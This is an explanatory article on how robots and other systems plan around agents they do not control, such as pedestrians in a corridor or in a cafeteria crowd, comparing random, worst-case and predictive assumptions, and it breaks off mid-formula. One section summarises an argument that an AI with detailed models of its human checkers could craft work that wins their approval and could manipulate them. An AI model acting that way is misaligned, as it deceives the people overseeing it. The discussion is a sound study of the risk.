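# Designing for random movement of agents you do not control, instead of predicting them

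## Three ways to treat an agent you do not control

Many engineered systems share their environment with uncontrolled agents, which are people, vehicles, robots or programs whose actions the designer cannot set. A delivery robot meets pedestrians, an automated car meets other drivers, and an airliner's collision-avoidance system must avoid aircraft flown by others. The designer can decide only how the system responds, and must assume something about how the agent will move to decide sensibly.

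Designers usually start from one of three assumptions. Under the random-movement assumption, the agent's moves come from a fixed probability distribution that doesn't depend on the agent's goals or on what the system does. Under the worst-case assumption, the designer lists every move the agent can make, called the movement set, and requires the system to succeed against the most harmful one, however unlikely. With a predictive model, the designer forecasts the agent's moves from its goals, its habits or data about it.

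LaValle (2012) drew finer distinctions in *Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, a tutorial for roboticists. He listed eight ways to model a moving obstacle, including a known path, free movement below a speed limit, random transitions, intentions and strategic play. He set aside total unpredictability, in which an obstacle might appear anywhere at any moment, because "A robot could only panic." Even the most cautious design therefore assumes something about what the other agent can do.

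The choice of assumption can determine whether a task has a solution. In a thought experiment from the same tutorial, a robot must pass through one of two openings to reach its goal, but a door that slides by itself always blocks one of them. If a demon controls the door to keep the robot out, no plan succeeds. A robot that replans from scratch whenever the door moves will run back and forth between the openings. If the door moves at random, the robot can wait beside either opening until it clears.

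### States, policies and games

The state is whatever a designer needs to know about the present in order to work out what can happen next. For a robot in a corridor with one pedestrian, the two positions and the time are enough. A disturbance is any influence on the system that the designer does not choose, which here means the pedestrian's movement. LaValle (2020), in *Basic Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, attributes disturbances to a fictitious decision maker called nature. The fiction is only a modelling convenience. At each step the system takes an action *u*, nature supplies a disturbance *θ*, and the present state *x* gives way to a new one:

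next state = *f*(*x*, *u*, *θ*)

Here *f* is the designer's model of how things move. If the designer could foresee every *θ*, a fixed list of actions would be enough. Otherwise, the same list leads to different states on different runs, so the designer needs a policy, which is a rule that gives the system's action in every situation. *Defining a plan* (LaValle, 2020) writes a policy as a function from states to actions, with the step number as a second input when the task has a fixed number of steps.

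A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the system's action. In LaValle's *Model Definition* (2020), the probability of *θ* given all past states and actions equals its probability given the current state *x* and action *u*. A walker who has just taken three steps left is therefore no more likely to take a fourth than any other walker in the same state. A designer who thinks momentum matters can add the walker's speed to the state. The random-movement assumption is stricter than an MDP requires, because it uses the same distribution for *θ* in every state and after every action.

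A two-player game replaces chance with a second decision maker that has its own aims. In a zero-sum game, the second player gains exactly what the first loses. Worst-case design amounts to playing such a game against an opponent who sees the system's action before moving. A game can also include both chance and an opponent. *Introducing nature* (LaValle, 2020) describes a Markov game, in which two players and random nature all affect the next state.

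For a single decision the difference between averaging and guarding against the worst comes down to one operation. Let *L*(*u*, *θ*) be the cost when the system does *u* and nature does *θ*. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, gives these two rules:

- probabilistic: choose the *u* with the smallest average cost, Σ *P*(*θ*) *L*(*u*, *θ*);
- worst case: choose the *u* with the smallest maximum cost, max *L*(*u*, *θ*) over all *θ* in the movement set.

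A designer with a predictive model can also use the averaging rule, updating the probabilities based on current evidence about the particular agent.

### A robot and a walker in a corridor

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. A robot's planned route will put it in a corridor cell at step 2, and a walker stands two cells away from that cell. The robot can cross as planned, or it can take a detour that avoids the walker altogether but carries a penalty of 3 for lost time. A collision carries a penalty of 20, and a crossing without a collision carries none. For now, the robot must commit before the walker moves.

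Suppose first that the walker moves at random: left, right or not at all, each with probability 1/3 and independently of earlier steps. Two steps give nine equally likely sequences, and only one, two moves toward the cell, brings the walker there at step 2. The probability of a collision is therefore 1/9, and the average penalty for crossing is 20/9, or about 2.22. That is less than 3, so the robot crosses. Crossing is the better choice whenever the chance of a collision is below 3/20, or 15%.

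The worst-case designer keeps the same three moves but ignores their probabilities. Two moves toward the cell are possible, so crossing may incur a penalty of 20, while the penalty for the detour is never more than 3. The robot therefore takes the detour, and would do so even if only one walker in a thousand ever entered the cell.

With a reliable forecast, the robot crosses when the walker is not coming and detours when it is. If one walker in nine is heading for the cell, the robot detours one time in nine, and its average cost falls to 0.33.

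| Robot's behaviour | Walker moves at random | Walker aimed at the cell | Walker certain to stay clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2.22 on average | 20 | 0 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detour only when a correct forecast shows the walker coming | 0.33 on average | 3 | 0 |

If the robot crosses on the assumption of random movement but the walker is heading for that cell, perhaps because there is a door beside it, a collision is certain. The penalty is 20, which is 17 more than for the detour. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the robot takes the detour and the walker does move at random, the robot incurs an average extra penalty of 3 − 2.22, or about 0.78 per trip.

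Because the two mistakes differ so much in price, a small doubt is enough to reverse the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the walker is aimed at the cell, and let the walker otherwise move at random. Crossing then costs

20*p* + (20/9)(1 − *p*)

on average. Setting this equal to 3 gives *p* = 7/160, about 4.4%. If more than roughly one walker in 23 is aimed at the cell, the detour is the better choice. A designer could watch a corridor for quite some time and still be unsure on which side of that figure it falls.

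Forecasts can also be wrong. Suppose that one walker in nine is coming, as before, and that the forecast misses half of those who are coming. It also raises false alarms about some of the others, and each false alarm makes the robot take an unnecessary detour. If the false-alarm rate is above about 35%, the robot would do better to ignore the forecast and cross every time.

Much of the trouble comes from making the robot commit at the start. Suppose it can look again after step 1 and still take the detour at the same penalty. A walker who is now one cell away has a 1/3 chance of stepping into the robot's path, which gives crossing an average penalty of 6.67, so the robot turns off. A walker two or three cells away cannot arrive in time, so the robot crosses. This policy has an average penalty of 1 against random movement, less than half that of crossing blindly, and a penalty of 3 against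 a walker aimed at the cell. The robot never collides with a walker who keeps to the three moves. The policy's worst result is no worse than that of an immediate detour, so designers who assume the worst case can adopt it as readily as those who assume random movement. A fast vehicle may be unable to turn off this late, and then the initial assumption matters a great deal.

### What the designer has to know

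To treat an agent's movement as random, the designer needs a probability for every move but doesn't need to know why the agent makes it. The best source is a record of many past encounters, together with some reason to think that future ones will resemble them. LaValle warns in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* that it is dangerous to draw conclusions from equal probabilities assigned because no record exists. Equal probabilities are less neutral than they look because they depend on how the designer divides the possibilities, as another section of the textbook, *The source of prior distributions* (2020), shows with the weather. Precipitation has a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are precipitation and clear sky, but 2/3 if they are rain, snow and clear sky.

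The same objection applies to the probabilities of 1/3 in the corridor example. If the designer leaves standing still off the list, the walker moves toward the cell with probability 1/2 at each step, the collision probability becomes 1/4, and crossing costs 5, so the robot should take the detour. If the designer counts standing still and turning round on the spot as separate moves, each of the four moves gets probability 1/4 and crossing costs only 1.25. The robot's decision to cross therefore depended on how the designer listed the moves, and only observation of real walkers could justify that list.

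Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023) point out in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* that a strategy built on probabilities, even accurate ones, is optimal only on average over many operations of the system. Its performance gets worse with any mismatch between the assumed distribution and the events that actually occur. They also argue that expected cost is an inadequate measure when safety requires a guarantee on every operation. For example, a robot could have a low average cost over ten thousand corridor crossings and still hit a person during one of them.

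A worst-case designer needs only the movement set, which saves a good deal of statistical work, but the boundary of that set is difficult to draw. If the set is too narrow, the guarantee fails the first time someone moves in a way it excludes, such as by running. If it is too wide, there may be no policy that can guarantee success, as an example in *Model Definition* illustrates. A decision maker starts at position 100 on the number line and wants to reach −1, 0 or 1. It can move two units per step, and nature can shift it by at most one unit either way. It therefore progresses between one and three units per step, which is never enough to jump over the three goal positions, so it is certain to arrive within 100 steps. If the decision maker can instead move only one unit and nature up to two, no policy can guarantee arrival, because nature can always push it backwards. Yet if nature's five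 possible shifts are equally likely, they cancel out on average, and a decision maker that keeps moving left gains an average of one unit per step, which makes the task a reasonable one.

Critics usually object that worst-case reasoning ignores good odds. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, imagines a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1000 euros that has a small chance of bouncing. Someone following the worst-case rule takes the euro, even knowing that the friend is wealthy. Dave and colleagues describe the same trade-off more neutrally, saying that the designer gives up average performance for a guarantee on each operation. They mention water reservoirs and power systems as fields where engineers have accepted it.

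LaValle observes that for virtually any decision reached by worst-case analysis, one can work backwards to probabilities under which averaging gives the same decision. This makes the two approaches look less distinct. In the corridor, a robot that always takes the detour behaves as if the chance of a collision were at least 15%, or as if at least 4.4% of otherwise random walkers were aimed at the cell. The designer can then ask whether anyone believes those numbers, which is more useful than asking whether the worst case is too pessimistic in general.

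Prediction requires the most information. A designer may fit a model to recorded movements, and LaValle notes that intentions then become important for keeping the model simple. A forecast based on goals requires the other agent's cost function, meaning how much it minds delay, effort or a collision. LaValle observes in *Concerns Regarding Game Theory* (2020) that this information is not available in most practical settings. If the agent is also reasoning about the system, the guesses can nest without end. A walker may wonder whether the robot will give way, and the designer must then guess what the walker believes about that. People may also change their strategy after a few encounters, so a model may fit this month's pedestrians less well than last month's.

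The 0.33 in the table counts against all this. When the robot has to commit at the start, no policy that treats every walker alike comes close to that figure in the corridor, and a designer who has good evidence about where people are going does much worse by ignoring that evidence.

### Origins in control theory and games against nature

Both ways of doing without a forecast have long histories in control theory, the study of how to steer systems subject to disturbances. Stochastic control treats disturbances as random variables with known distributions and minimises the expected cost; Dave and colleagues call it the most common approach. Minimax control minimises the maximum cost. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces the use of minimax control for uncertain systems to Hans Witsenhausen's doctoral thesis. His work appeared as a Massachusetts Institute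 of Technology report, *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems* (1966).

Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes carried the idea further in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971), where they looked for feedback rules that guarantee the state stays within a specified region despite disturbances. In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (1973), they considered uncertain quantities that have no probabilities attached and are known only to belong to given sets. They proposed solving such problems in general by dynamic programming, which computes the best action in every state by working backwards from the final step. Stochastic control uses the same backward calculation but averages over the disturbances, whereas minimax control takes a maximum.

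Computer scientists have also studied random opponents, but they started from two-player games in which each side plays to win. Papadimitriou (1985), in *Games against nature*, replaced one side with chance. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, explains that the opponent picks each move by tossing fair coins, and the question is whether the other player has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1/2.

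In general, a problem is no easier when the opponent moves at random than when the opponent is trying to win. Papadimitriou's main result is that games against nature, where the opponent moves at random, capture exactly the class of problems known as PSPACE, which a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Games against a strategic opponent capture the same class, provided that both players see every move and the number of rounds stays within a similar limit. In one of Papadimitriou's examples, which is close to a robot's task, a traveller must cross a network whose links fail at random along the way, with probabilities that depend on where the traveller is. Deciding whether some strategy gets through with probability at least 1/2 is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

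The result concerns how hard it is to find a good strategy, not how well that strategy performs, which may be far better against random movement than against an enemy. It matters for problems with a short description and an enormous number of states, such as a concourse with fifty walkers. In these problems, a designer who assumes random movement cannot count on an easier computation than one who assumes the worst. The corridor is unaffected because a designer can list all its states on one sheet of paper.

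## Deciding whether to predict the other agent

A designer can settle much of the choice between assuming random movement, assuming the worst case and forecasting by asking four questions. Does the agent react to the system? Does it gain when the system fails? Are there records from the place where the system will run? How much harm would a wrong forecast do? The order helps because an early answer can make a later one irrelevant. For example, years of data on ordinary drivers are of little use if a driver wants to cause a crash.

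### Four questions about the agent

Modeling an agent's movement as random assumes that the agent does not react to the system. This is roughly right for an agent that cannot see the system or has no time to change course, but wrong for most pedestrians. *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces* (Lo, Alkoby and Stone) cites a study which found that, in the most dangerous cases, people whose paths crossed began to adjust about 2.5 seconds before the likely collision.

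The effect of assuming random movement also depends on how people react to the robot. The designer overestimates the danger if people step aside, so the robot waits when it could have gone, and underestimates the danger if they come closer. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) describes a cafeteria customer who noticed that the robot turned on the spot whenever someone blocked its way, and who moved round with it to stay in front.

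A thief, a rival in a game or a program trained to exploit the system's policy gains from the system's failure, and will look for moves that chance would rarely produce. Worst-case reasoning suits such agents. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) distinguishes road traffic from zero-sum games such as chess. Worst-case reasoning suits traffic less well because most drivers also want to avoid a crash, and a car that treats them all as enemies makes no use of this.

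The designer should ask where the data came from as well as how much there is. Forecasting whether someone will turn left at a junction requires information that distinguishes people who turn left from those who go straight on, not just a count of how many turn. Trautman and colleagues got this information by dividing a cafeteria floor into a grid, recording how long customers lingered in each cell, and treating the busiest cells as likely destinations. They acknowledge that it is restrictive to assume such records exist before the robot runs.

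How much harm a wrong forecast does depends largely on whether the system can still change its plan, as the robot in the corridor could after a new observation. A slow robot that stops within half a second can safely make many wrong forecasts, but a fast vehicle can make very few.

### Forecasts that fail around robots

Many researchers build pedestrian models from recordings of people walking among other people. Lo and colleagues object that people behave differently around a robot, and cite work by Pfeiffer and colleagues (2016) in which this difference made such models ineffective. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would not show how people behave around a robot.

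Lo and colleagues put a robot in a public space, programmed it not to slow down until a collision was imminent, and interviewed the people it met. Some pedestrians always gave way, and a few explained that they could not tell what the robot would do. Others never gave way, and some of them complained that the robot should have waited. A single forecast for all pedestrians would be wrong about one group or the other.

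Their own planner still uses a forecast, but relies on it less as a collision gets closer. It divides the approach into periods of one second, and the robot chooses its actions to maximise

(average reward over the earlier periods) + (worst-case value in the last period before the paths cross).

A bad guess three seconds out does little harm because the robot can correct it, but a bad guess in the final second means a collision. Planning for the worst case over the whole approach would make the robot overly cautious from the start.

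Lo and colleagues tested the planner in simulation from 100 starting positions, with one robot and one pedestrian crossing its path. The planner always assumed that the pedestrian would share the work of avoiding a collision. The simulated pedestrian did so in one set of trials, always yielded in another, and expected the robot to yield in a third. They deliberately included pedestrians who did not fit the planner's assumption, because testing a planner against its own model of people hides the effect of errors in that model. The robot never collided with a pedestrian, but it often slowed down when the pedestrian would not yield.

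The result is encouraging but limited. The planner found the worst case by sampling ten possible human actions, so it could miss a harmful action outside that sample. The safety guarantee holds only if the pedestrian's movement set is accurate, and Lo and colleagues say they cannot confirm that without trials among real people. They also left out people who deliberately follow or block a robot, such as the cafeteria customer.

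### Confident and wrong

A forecast can also become more certain while remaining wrong. Many planners keep a list of possible goals for each agent and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal after every move. Suppose the list contains two goals, A and B, that start out equally likely. A step toward A has probability 0.95 if the agent is going to A and 0.05 if it is going to B. After three steps toward A, the odds in favour of A are 19 × 19 × 19 to 1, or 6,859 to 1, and the planner assigns A a probability above 99.98%.

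Suppose the agent is actually following the robot, which is standing near A. The calculation is correct, but it could never favour "follow the robot" because that option was not on the list. When the robot moves away, the agent follows it and the forecast fails, after the planner has stopped allowing for anything else. Methods that attach statistical guarantees to forecasts can limit this danger, but they also require assumptions.

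A fixed random distribution is less informative but does not sharpen in this way. Comparing two of the planners in Zhu and Lin's experiments comes close to isolating the effect. Both started by giving equal probability to every cell that might be an opponent's goal, derived the opponent's move probabilities from those beliefs, and solved the resulting MDP. One planner updated its beliefs and re-solved the MDP after every move, while the other kept its initial beliefs throughout. Keeping them is close to assuming random movement, though the move probabilities still varied with the opponent's position.

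On a small map with one opponent, updating beliefs about the opponent cut the average score (lower is better) from 6.62 to 4.76 steps when the opponent mostly headed for its own goal. When the opponent sometimes chased the planner's agent, updating made almost no difference, with scores of 5.00 and 4.96. On a somewhat larger map, Zhu and Lin could not run the updating planner because it needed too much computation. Of the planners they did run against a chaser there, the one with fixed beliefs scored best, at 7.28. This is limited evidence from a grid world, but it fits the general expectation that learning an agent's goal helps when the agent has a goal of the kind the model allows.

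### Planning against fifty agents

The computation that forecasting requires is a separate objection to it. The full experiment tested 13 planners on grids with 2 to 50 agents, each trying to reach its own goal cell. Each planner controlled one agent and could see every agent's position, but had no information about the others' goals or strategies. The score was the average path length, so lower was better, and a run with a collision counted as the longest length allowed, 256 steps on the largest map.

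If each agent has five possible moves, 20 agents have about 95 trillion joint moves at each step, and 50 agents have about 9 × 10³⁴. Planners that worked through every combination soon became unusable, and the other planners that modelled opponents had to sample possible futures instead.

The simplest alternative was what Zhu and Lin call a safe-agent. It works in two stages:

1. It rejects every action that could cause a collision if some other agent made an unlucky move.
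2. From the actions left, it picks the one that leaves the shortest route to the goal, as if nobody else were there.

A safe-agent needs a movement set for the next step but no probabilities. However, another agent that stops on its only shortest route can block it forever. Zhu and Lin therefore built an enhanced version that treats a neighbour as an obstacle once it has stood still for long enough, and plans a route around it.

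| Agents on the map | Behaviour of the others | Safe-agent | Enhanced safe-agent | Best planner that modelled opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (smallest map) | Mostly goal-directed | 7.33 | 4.95 | 4.74 |
| 2 (smallest map) | Sometimes chasing | 5.18 | 5.18 | 4.96 |
| 4 | Mostly goal-directed | 13.53 | 8.44 | 8.26 |
| 4 | Sometimes chasing | 11.43 | 11.76 | 13.65 |
| 20 | Mostly goal-directed | 73.92 | 35.52 | 56.04 |
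| 20 | Sometimes chasing | 40.26 | 40.62 | 64.02 |
| 50 | Mostly goal-directed | 111.80 | 74.60 | 119.26 |
| 50 | Sometimes chasing | 79.42 | 79.84 | 132.87 |

Modelling opponents was slightly better with two agents and much worse with 20 or 50. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the small differences in the first rows mean little. The gap at the larger sizes also depends on the computer. Zhu and Lin ran these planners on a desktop machine, and a faster one would allow a deeper search, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that the planners could handle only a few more agents.

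These results support worst-case reasoning over a short horizon rather than random movement. Zhu and Lin liken the safe-agent to a minimax search. The safe-agent also performed far worse than its enhanced version against goal-directed agents, because it waited for agents that would never move.

The enhancement itself relies on a small forecast, that a stopped agent will stay where it is. This was usually right for goal-directed agents, which stop for good when they reach their goals. With 50 agents on the map, the enhancement shortened the journey by a third, cutting the average score from 111.80 to 74.60. When all 50 agents used the same planner, it made the journey almost three times as long, raising the score from 76.65 to 209.15. This was probably because many of the stationary agents were only waiting for each other, and they all set off around each other at once.

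### Leaving people out of the model altogether

Some AI safety researchers have a different reason to avoid predicting people, which concerns systems far more capable than a delivery robot. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged caution about general-purpose AI systems that contain models of human preferences or behaviour, and asked for more practical work on systems without such models.

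Kumar and Garrabrant argue that when an AI system has a detailed model of the people checking its work, their approval is weaker evidence that the work is good. Suppose a system designs a transit network and people check the result. If the system knows nothing about them, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has a detailed model of them, it may have found a design that suits their judgement more than it suits the city. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. Knowledge of how people react is useful both for helping them and for manipulating them, so a mistake in a system with that knowledge could do more harm than the same mistake in a system without it.

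Several readers replied that this gives up too much. They argued that the most useful systems will draw on the most information about what people want, and that a developer with competitors may be unwilling to build anything less. Others doubted that a designer can keep human assumptions out of a system. These assumptions enter through the training data, the wording of the task and even the choice of which details to ignore, so a designer who removes the explicit model of people may be left with a hidden one that is harder to inspect. Another reader questioned whether modelling people is a short step from manipulating them, since a police program that predicts which crimes detectives can solve is very different from a program that can commit the perfect crime. Human oversight also conflicts with avoiding models of people, because a system that learns from human supervisors will learn about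 them.

Kumar and Garrabrant already concede that a transit system is for people, and that it is hard even to state the task without describing them. Their case is strongest for narrow technical tasks and weakens when a system has to move among people.

A similar preference appears in work on proving AI systems safe against a mathematical model of the world. The model has to describe the physics around the system, but it would probably be easier to trust if it did not also have to describe human behaviour. It need not be exact, since engineers who verify aircraft controllers already get useful guarantees from simplified models. A monitor can also switch the system to a safe mode when events stop fitting the model.

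These points don't make a case for random movement, because a designer who wants to avoid modelling people's goals can instead plan for the worst case within a set of possible movements, such as every position a person could reach at running speed. Assuming random movement still involves a model of human behaviour, though a very simple one, when the probabilities come from watching people. A designer worried about manipulation may value that simplicity, but the worst-case assumption also leaves out people's motives and reactions.

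### The freezing robot

The best-known argument for prediction is that robots in crowded spaces tend to stop and stay stopped when they treat people as independent moving obstacles. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed this "freezing robot problem" in 2010, and Trautman and Patel set out the argument again in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*.

It starts with a robot that forecasts each pedestrian separately. Suppose the forecast is that a person keeps walking at the present velocity, apart from an independent random change each second with standard deviation *s*. The changes accumulate, and after *n* seconds the standard deviation of the person's position along any one direction is

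*s* × √(*n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6).

If *s* is 0.2 metres per second, this comes to 0.2 metres after one second, 1.5 metres after five and 3.9 metres after ten. The person's possible positions soon cover most of a corridor.

The robot then looks for a path with a low chance of collision. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of getting in the way of a path, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. In a dense crowd every path has a similar risk, so the robot calculates that the safest plan is to stay put or edge along a wall. Planning again a second later doesn't help, because the crowd is still there.

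Most engineers would respond by improving the forecast. Some have built better models of individual walkers, and others have planned as if the robot had already received the measurements it would make later, which keeps the uncertainty small. Trautman and Krause's central claim is that no improvement of this kind is enough. Let *J*(*path*, *future*) be the cost of a robot path when the crowd moves in a particular way. A planner that knew the future could choose the cheapest path for each one, so its average cost,

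E[min *J*(*path*, *future*)],

is a lower bound on what any planner without that knowledge can achieve. In a packed crowd even this bound is high. If people are walking shoulder to shoulder toward the robot, no gap is wide enough, and knowing exactly where each person will be only confirms that there is no way through.

Real pedestrians regularly get through such crowds because people make room. In an example from Trautman and Patel, a group walking in tight formation spreads out when its members notice someone coming the other way, to let that person pass. So "perfect prediction" in this argument means perfect knowledge of what people would do if they ignored the robot. The mistake is to treat people's movement as independent of the robot's, and the random-movement assumption does the same by definition.

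Trautman and Krause's remedy was to forecast the robot and the crowd together, with the robot as one more member of the crowd. They called the method interacting Gaussian processes (IGP). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, here learned from examples of how people walk, and the method gives one to each agent, including the robot. It then multiplies the separate forecasts together, along with a factor for every pair of agents at every moment:

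1 − *α* exp(−*d*/2*h*²).

Here *d* is the distance between the two agents, *h* sets the safety margin and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. When two agents are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. When they are in the same place, it drops to 1 − *α*, which makes that combination of paths very unlikely. The remaining probability goes to combinations in which everyone shifts a little and nobody collides. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, observes the crowd and repeats.

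### Trials in a university cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested the idea among real lunchtime crowds. Their robot had to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, with between five and thirty customers in the room. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, to imitate what sensors on board could supply. Over about three months the team attempted some 800 runs and collected 488. (Customers barely noticed the first version of the robot, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.)

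They compared IGP with four alternatives. One was a multiple-goal version of IGP, which also forecast where customers were heading. A noncooperative planner used much the same destination forecasts but did not model the interaction between people and the robot. A reactive planner drove straight toward the goal, looked only half a second ahead, and slowed or stopped whenever a collision seemed possible. In the fourth, people steered the robot by remote control.

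Trautman and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot, which happened whenever it came within one metre of a person and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision. By this measure, which counts emergency stops rather than collisions, the noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its runs, IGP in 28% and multiple-goal IGP in 19%.

These totals exaggerate the difference because the planners did not face equally dense crowds. The noncooperative planner had more of its runs in the densest crowds, where every planner did badly, and IGP had more than a third of its runs in crowds so thin that no planner had an unsafe run. Trautman and colleagues also give the counts at each density. For a fairer comparison, the last column below applies each planner's failure rate at each density to the mix of crowds that the noncooperative planner met.

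| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| IGP | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Multiple-goal IGP | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The adjusted figures are rough, since some densities had only a handful of runs. They suggest that modelling cooperation and goals together halved the rate of emergency stops, while the unadjusted totals suggest a reduction of more than two-thirds. Forecasting goals also looks more useful after the adjustment than Trautman and colleagues concluded when they argued that cooperation matters more than predicting individuals. In comparable crowds, adding goals to IGP lowers the rate further, from 42% to 32%.

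The noncooperative robot often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd but could not steer accurately enough to do so safely. Robots using the cooperative planners were more likely to move into the crowd, and people then made room. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all of these planners failed consistently.

Designers should also consider the reactive planner, which never needed an emergency stop and used almost no forecast. However, it slowed down sharply as the crowd thickened and could make no progress at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. That may be acceptable for a robot that carries laundry at night, but in a busy cafeteria at noon the robot would be stuck until the crowd thinned. A motionless robot also leaves people unsure whether it is waiting for them or switched off.

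### Whether people will make way

Trautman and Patel object to one way of modelling interaction, in which the robot picks a path and the model predicts how everyone will adapt to it. Such a model implies that the robot can control the crowd, so a planner that uses it may rely on people to jump aside. They warn that this would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In their view, a joint forecast avoids the problem because the robot adapts to people as much as they adapt to it.

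That answer is only partly convincing. The most probable joint plan may still depend on a person stepping left so that the robot can pass on the right, and the person may not do so. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct predictions and that this assumption is presumably untrue. The method would be a poor fit for the people who told Lo and colleagues that the robot should have waited. The cafeteria robot was slow, replanned constantly and had an operator a few metres away, so a wrong guess usually ended in an emergency stop, but the same guess by a car would be much more serious.

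However, the cafeteria trial answers part of Lo and colleagues' criticism. Trautman and colleagues wrote the interaction factor by hand instead of learning it from recordings of people among other people, and they tested it on a real robot that customers could see. The trial does not show whether the interaction factor would work with other customers, or with the same ones after a year of getting used to the robot.

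Trautman and Patel later compared a newer version of IGP with other planners on recorded pedestrian movements. Over 61 full-length journeys, a robot using IGP came within 0.3 metres of someone in 15% of runs. The figure was 50% for the dynamic window approach, a widely used reactive method, and 47% for a planner trained through trial and error (reinforcement learning). The people in the recordings came that close in 5% of cases. When the researchers replaced IGP's forecasts of individuals with straight lines, IGP's figure rose to 26%, about half that of the dynamic window approach. A designer with poor forecasts of individuals may still gain from modelling how people and robots avoid each other.

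These planners had considerable help, because their target at every moment was the next position of the person whose journey they were repeating. Trautman and Patel sensibly note that simulated tests like these can show that a planner will probably fail in the real world, but not that it will work.

Research published in 2026 mostly still pursues joint prediction. *NavThinker* (2026) criticises systems that train a predictor separately and hand its output to a planner, because the planner's choices cannot affect the forecast. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) estimates how cooperative each pedestrian is and uses reinforcement learning to adjust how far ahead the robot plans to suit the crowd. This could help with crowds where some people yield and others don't, if the estimates remain accurate around a robot.

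Other recent planners rely less on knowing what any individual wants. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the robot join a group of people already going its way. In tests on replayed recordings and in simulations with reacting pedestrians, the robot froze less often than it did with the reactive and learning-based planners they compared. In *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026) learn maps of how people usually flow through a building and combine them with current observations to predict where congestion will slow the robot down, then choose a route by solving an MDP. They tested this planner on crowd data from a shopping mall and in a simulated museum.

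The method of Bernagozzi and colleagues is still prediction, but it shows that a designer can predict a lot from local movement statistics without modeling why people are there. That may be enough for a robot choosing a route through a museum, but to squeeze past a particular visitor in a doorway, the robot needs to predict whether that visitor will move.

### Which answers favour which assumption

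Treating an agent's movement as random works best when the agent hardly reacts to the system and has nothing to gain if the system fails. You also need good data on how often the agent makes each move, few clues to what it will do next, and a task where a small, known rate of failure is acceptable. If one of these conditions isn't met, the table gives the alternative.

The answers can conflict. Pedestrians near a fast vehicle react to it, which favours prediction, but an error could kill someone, which favours planning for the worst case. The designer can use both approaches in one encounter. Lo and colleagues used a forecast while there was time to correct it and worst-case reasoning for the last second. A similar division would suit many systems that can observe the agent again before they commit to an action.

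| Question | Answer | Assumption favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent react to the system? | Hardly, or too late to matter | Random movement, or a forecast of the agent alone | Its moves are nearly independent of the system's |
| | It makes room, and space is tight | Predictive model that includes the reaction | Ignoring cooperation can freeze the system |
| | It may approach or block the system | Worst case | Moves toward the system are more common than chance suggests |
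| Does it gain from the system's failure? | No | Random movement or prediction | Its ordinary behaviour is a fair guide |
| | Yes | Worst case | It will seek out moves that are rare on average |
| Is there data from the setting of use? | Yes, with the system present and clues to individual intentions | Predictive model | The forecast covers reactions to the system |
| | Yes, but only how often each move occurs | Random movement | The frequencies are all it needs |
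| | No, or only from a different setting | Worst case, using physical limits | Neither a forecast nor a distribution has a sound basis |
| What does a wrong forecast cost? | A short delay, with time to correct it | Predictive model | Good forecasts save time and bad ones do little damage |
| | Serious harm, with no time to correct it | Worst case, at least for the final moments | Average performance is no protection in a single encounter |
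| | Serious harm, but guarding against every move leaves no workable policy | Random movement with well-measured probabilities | The designer can at least calculate and limit the risk |

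## Writing the requirement: which movements, how likely, and what must hold

A designer who decides to assume random movement still has to write the assumption down, so that other people can build to it and test it. Suppose the specification for the corridor robot consists of one sentence:

> The robot shall cope with random movement by pedestrians.

Two engineers could follow this and build quite different robots. One might test with walkers who dither on the spot, and the other with walkers who pick a direction at random and keep going. The sentence also gives no number of walkers and no length of time, and a robot that hits somebody once in a thousand crossings may or may not be coping. A complete wording is longer:

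> Time runs in steps of one second. The corridor contains up to two walkers, each starting at least three cells from the robot. At every step, each walker moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stands still, with probability 1/3 each. Every move is independent of that walker's earlier moves, the other walker's moves and the robot's actions. In a crossing of at most 30 steps, the probability that the robot and a walker share a cell, or swap cells in one step, is at most 1 in 1,000. The robot reaches the far end within the 30 steps in at least 95% of crossings.

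The phrase about swapping cells is needed because a robot and a walker in neighbouring cells could otherwise pass through each other without the test software recording a collision. The last sentence rules out a robot that meets the rest of the requirement by never leaving its charging dock.

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe a notation that makes such sentences harder to misread. It has an operator G, for "always", which expresses safety, and an operator F, for "eventually", which expresses reaching a goal. Either can carry a time limit. With a probability in front, the two aims of the corridor robot become

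P( G[0,30] no collision ) ≥ 0.999
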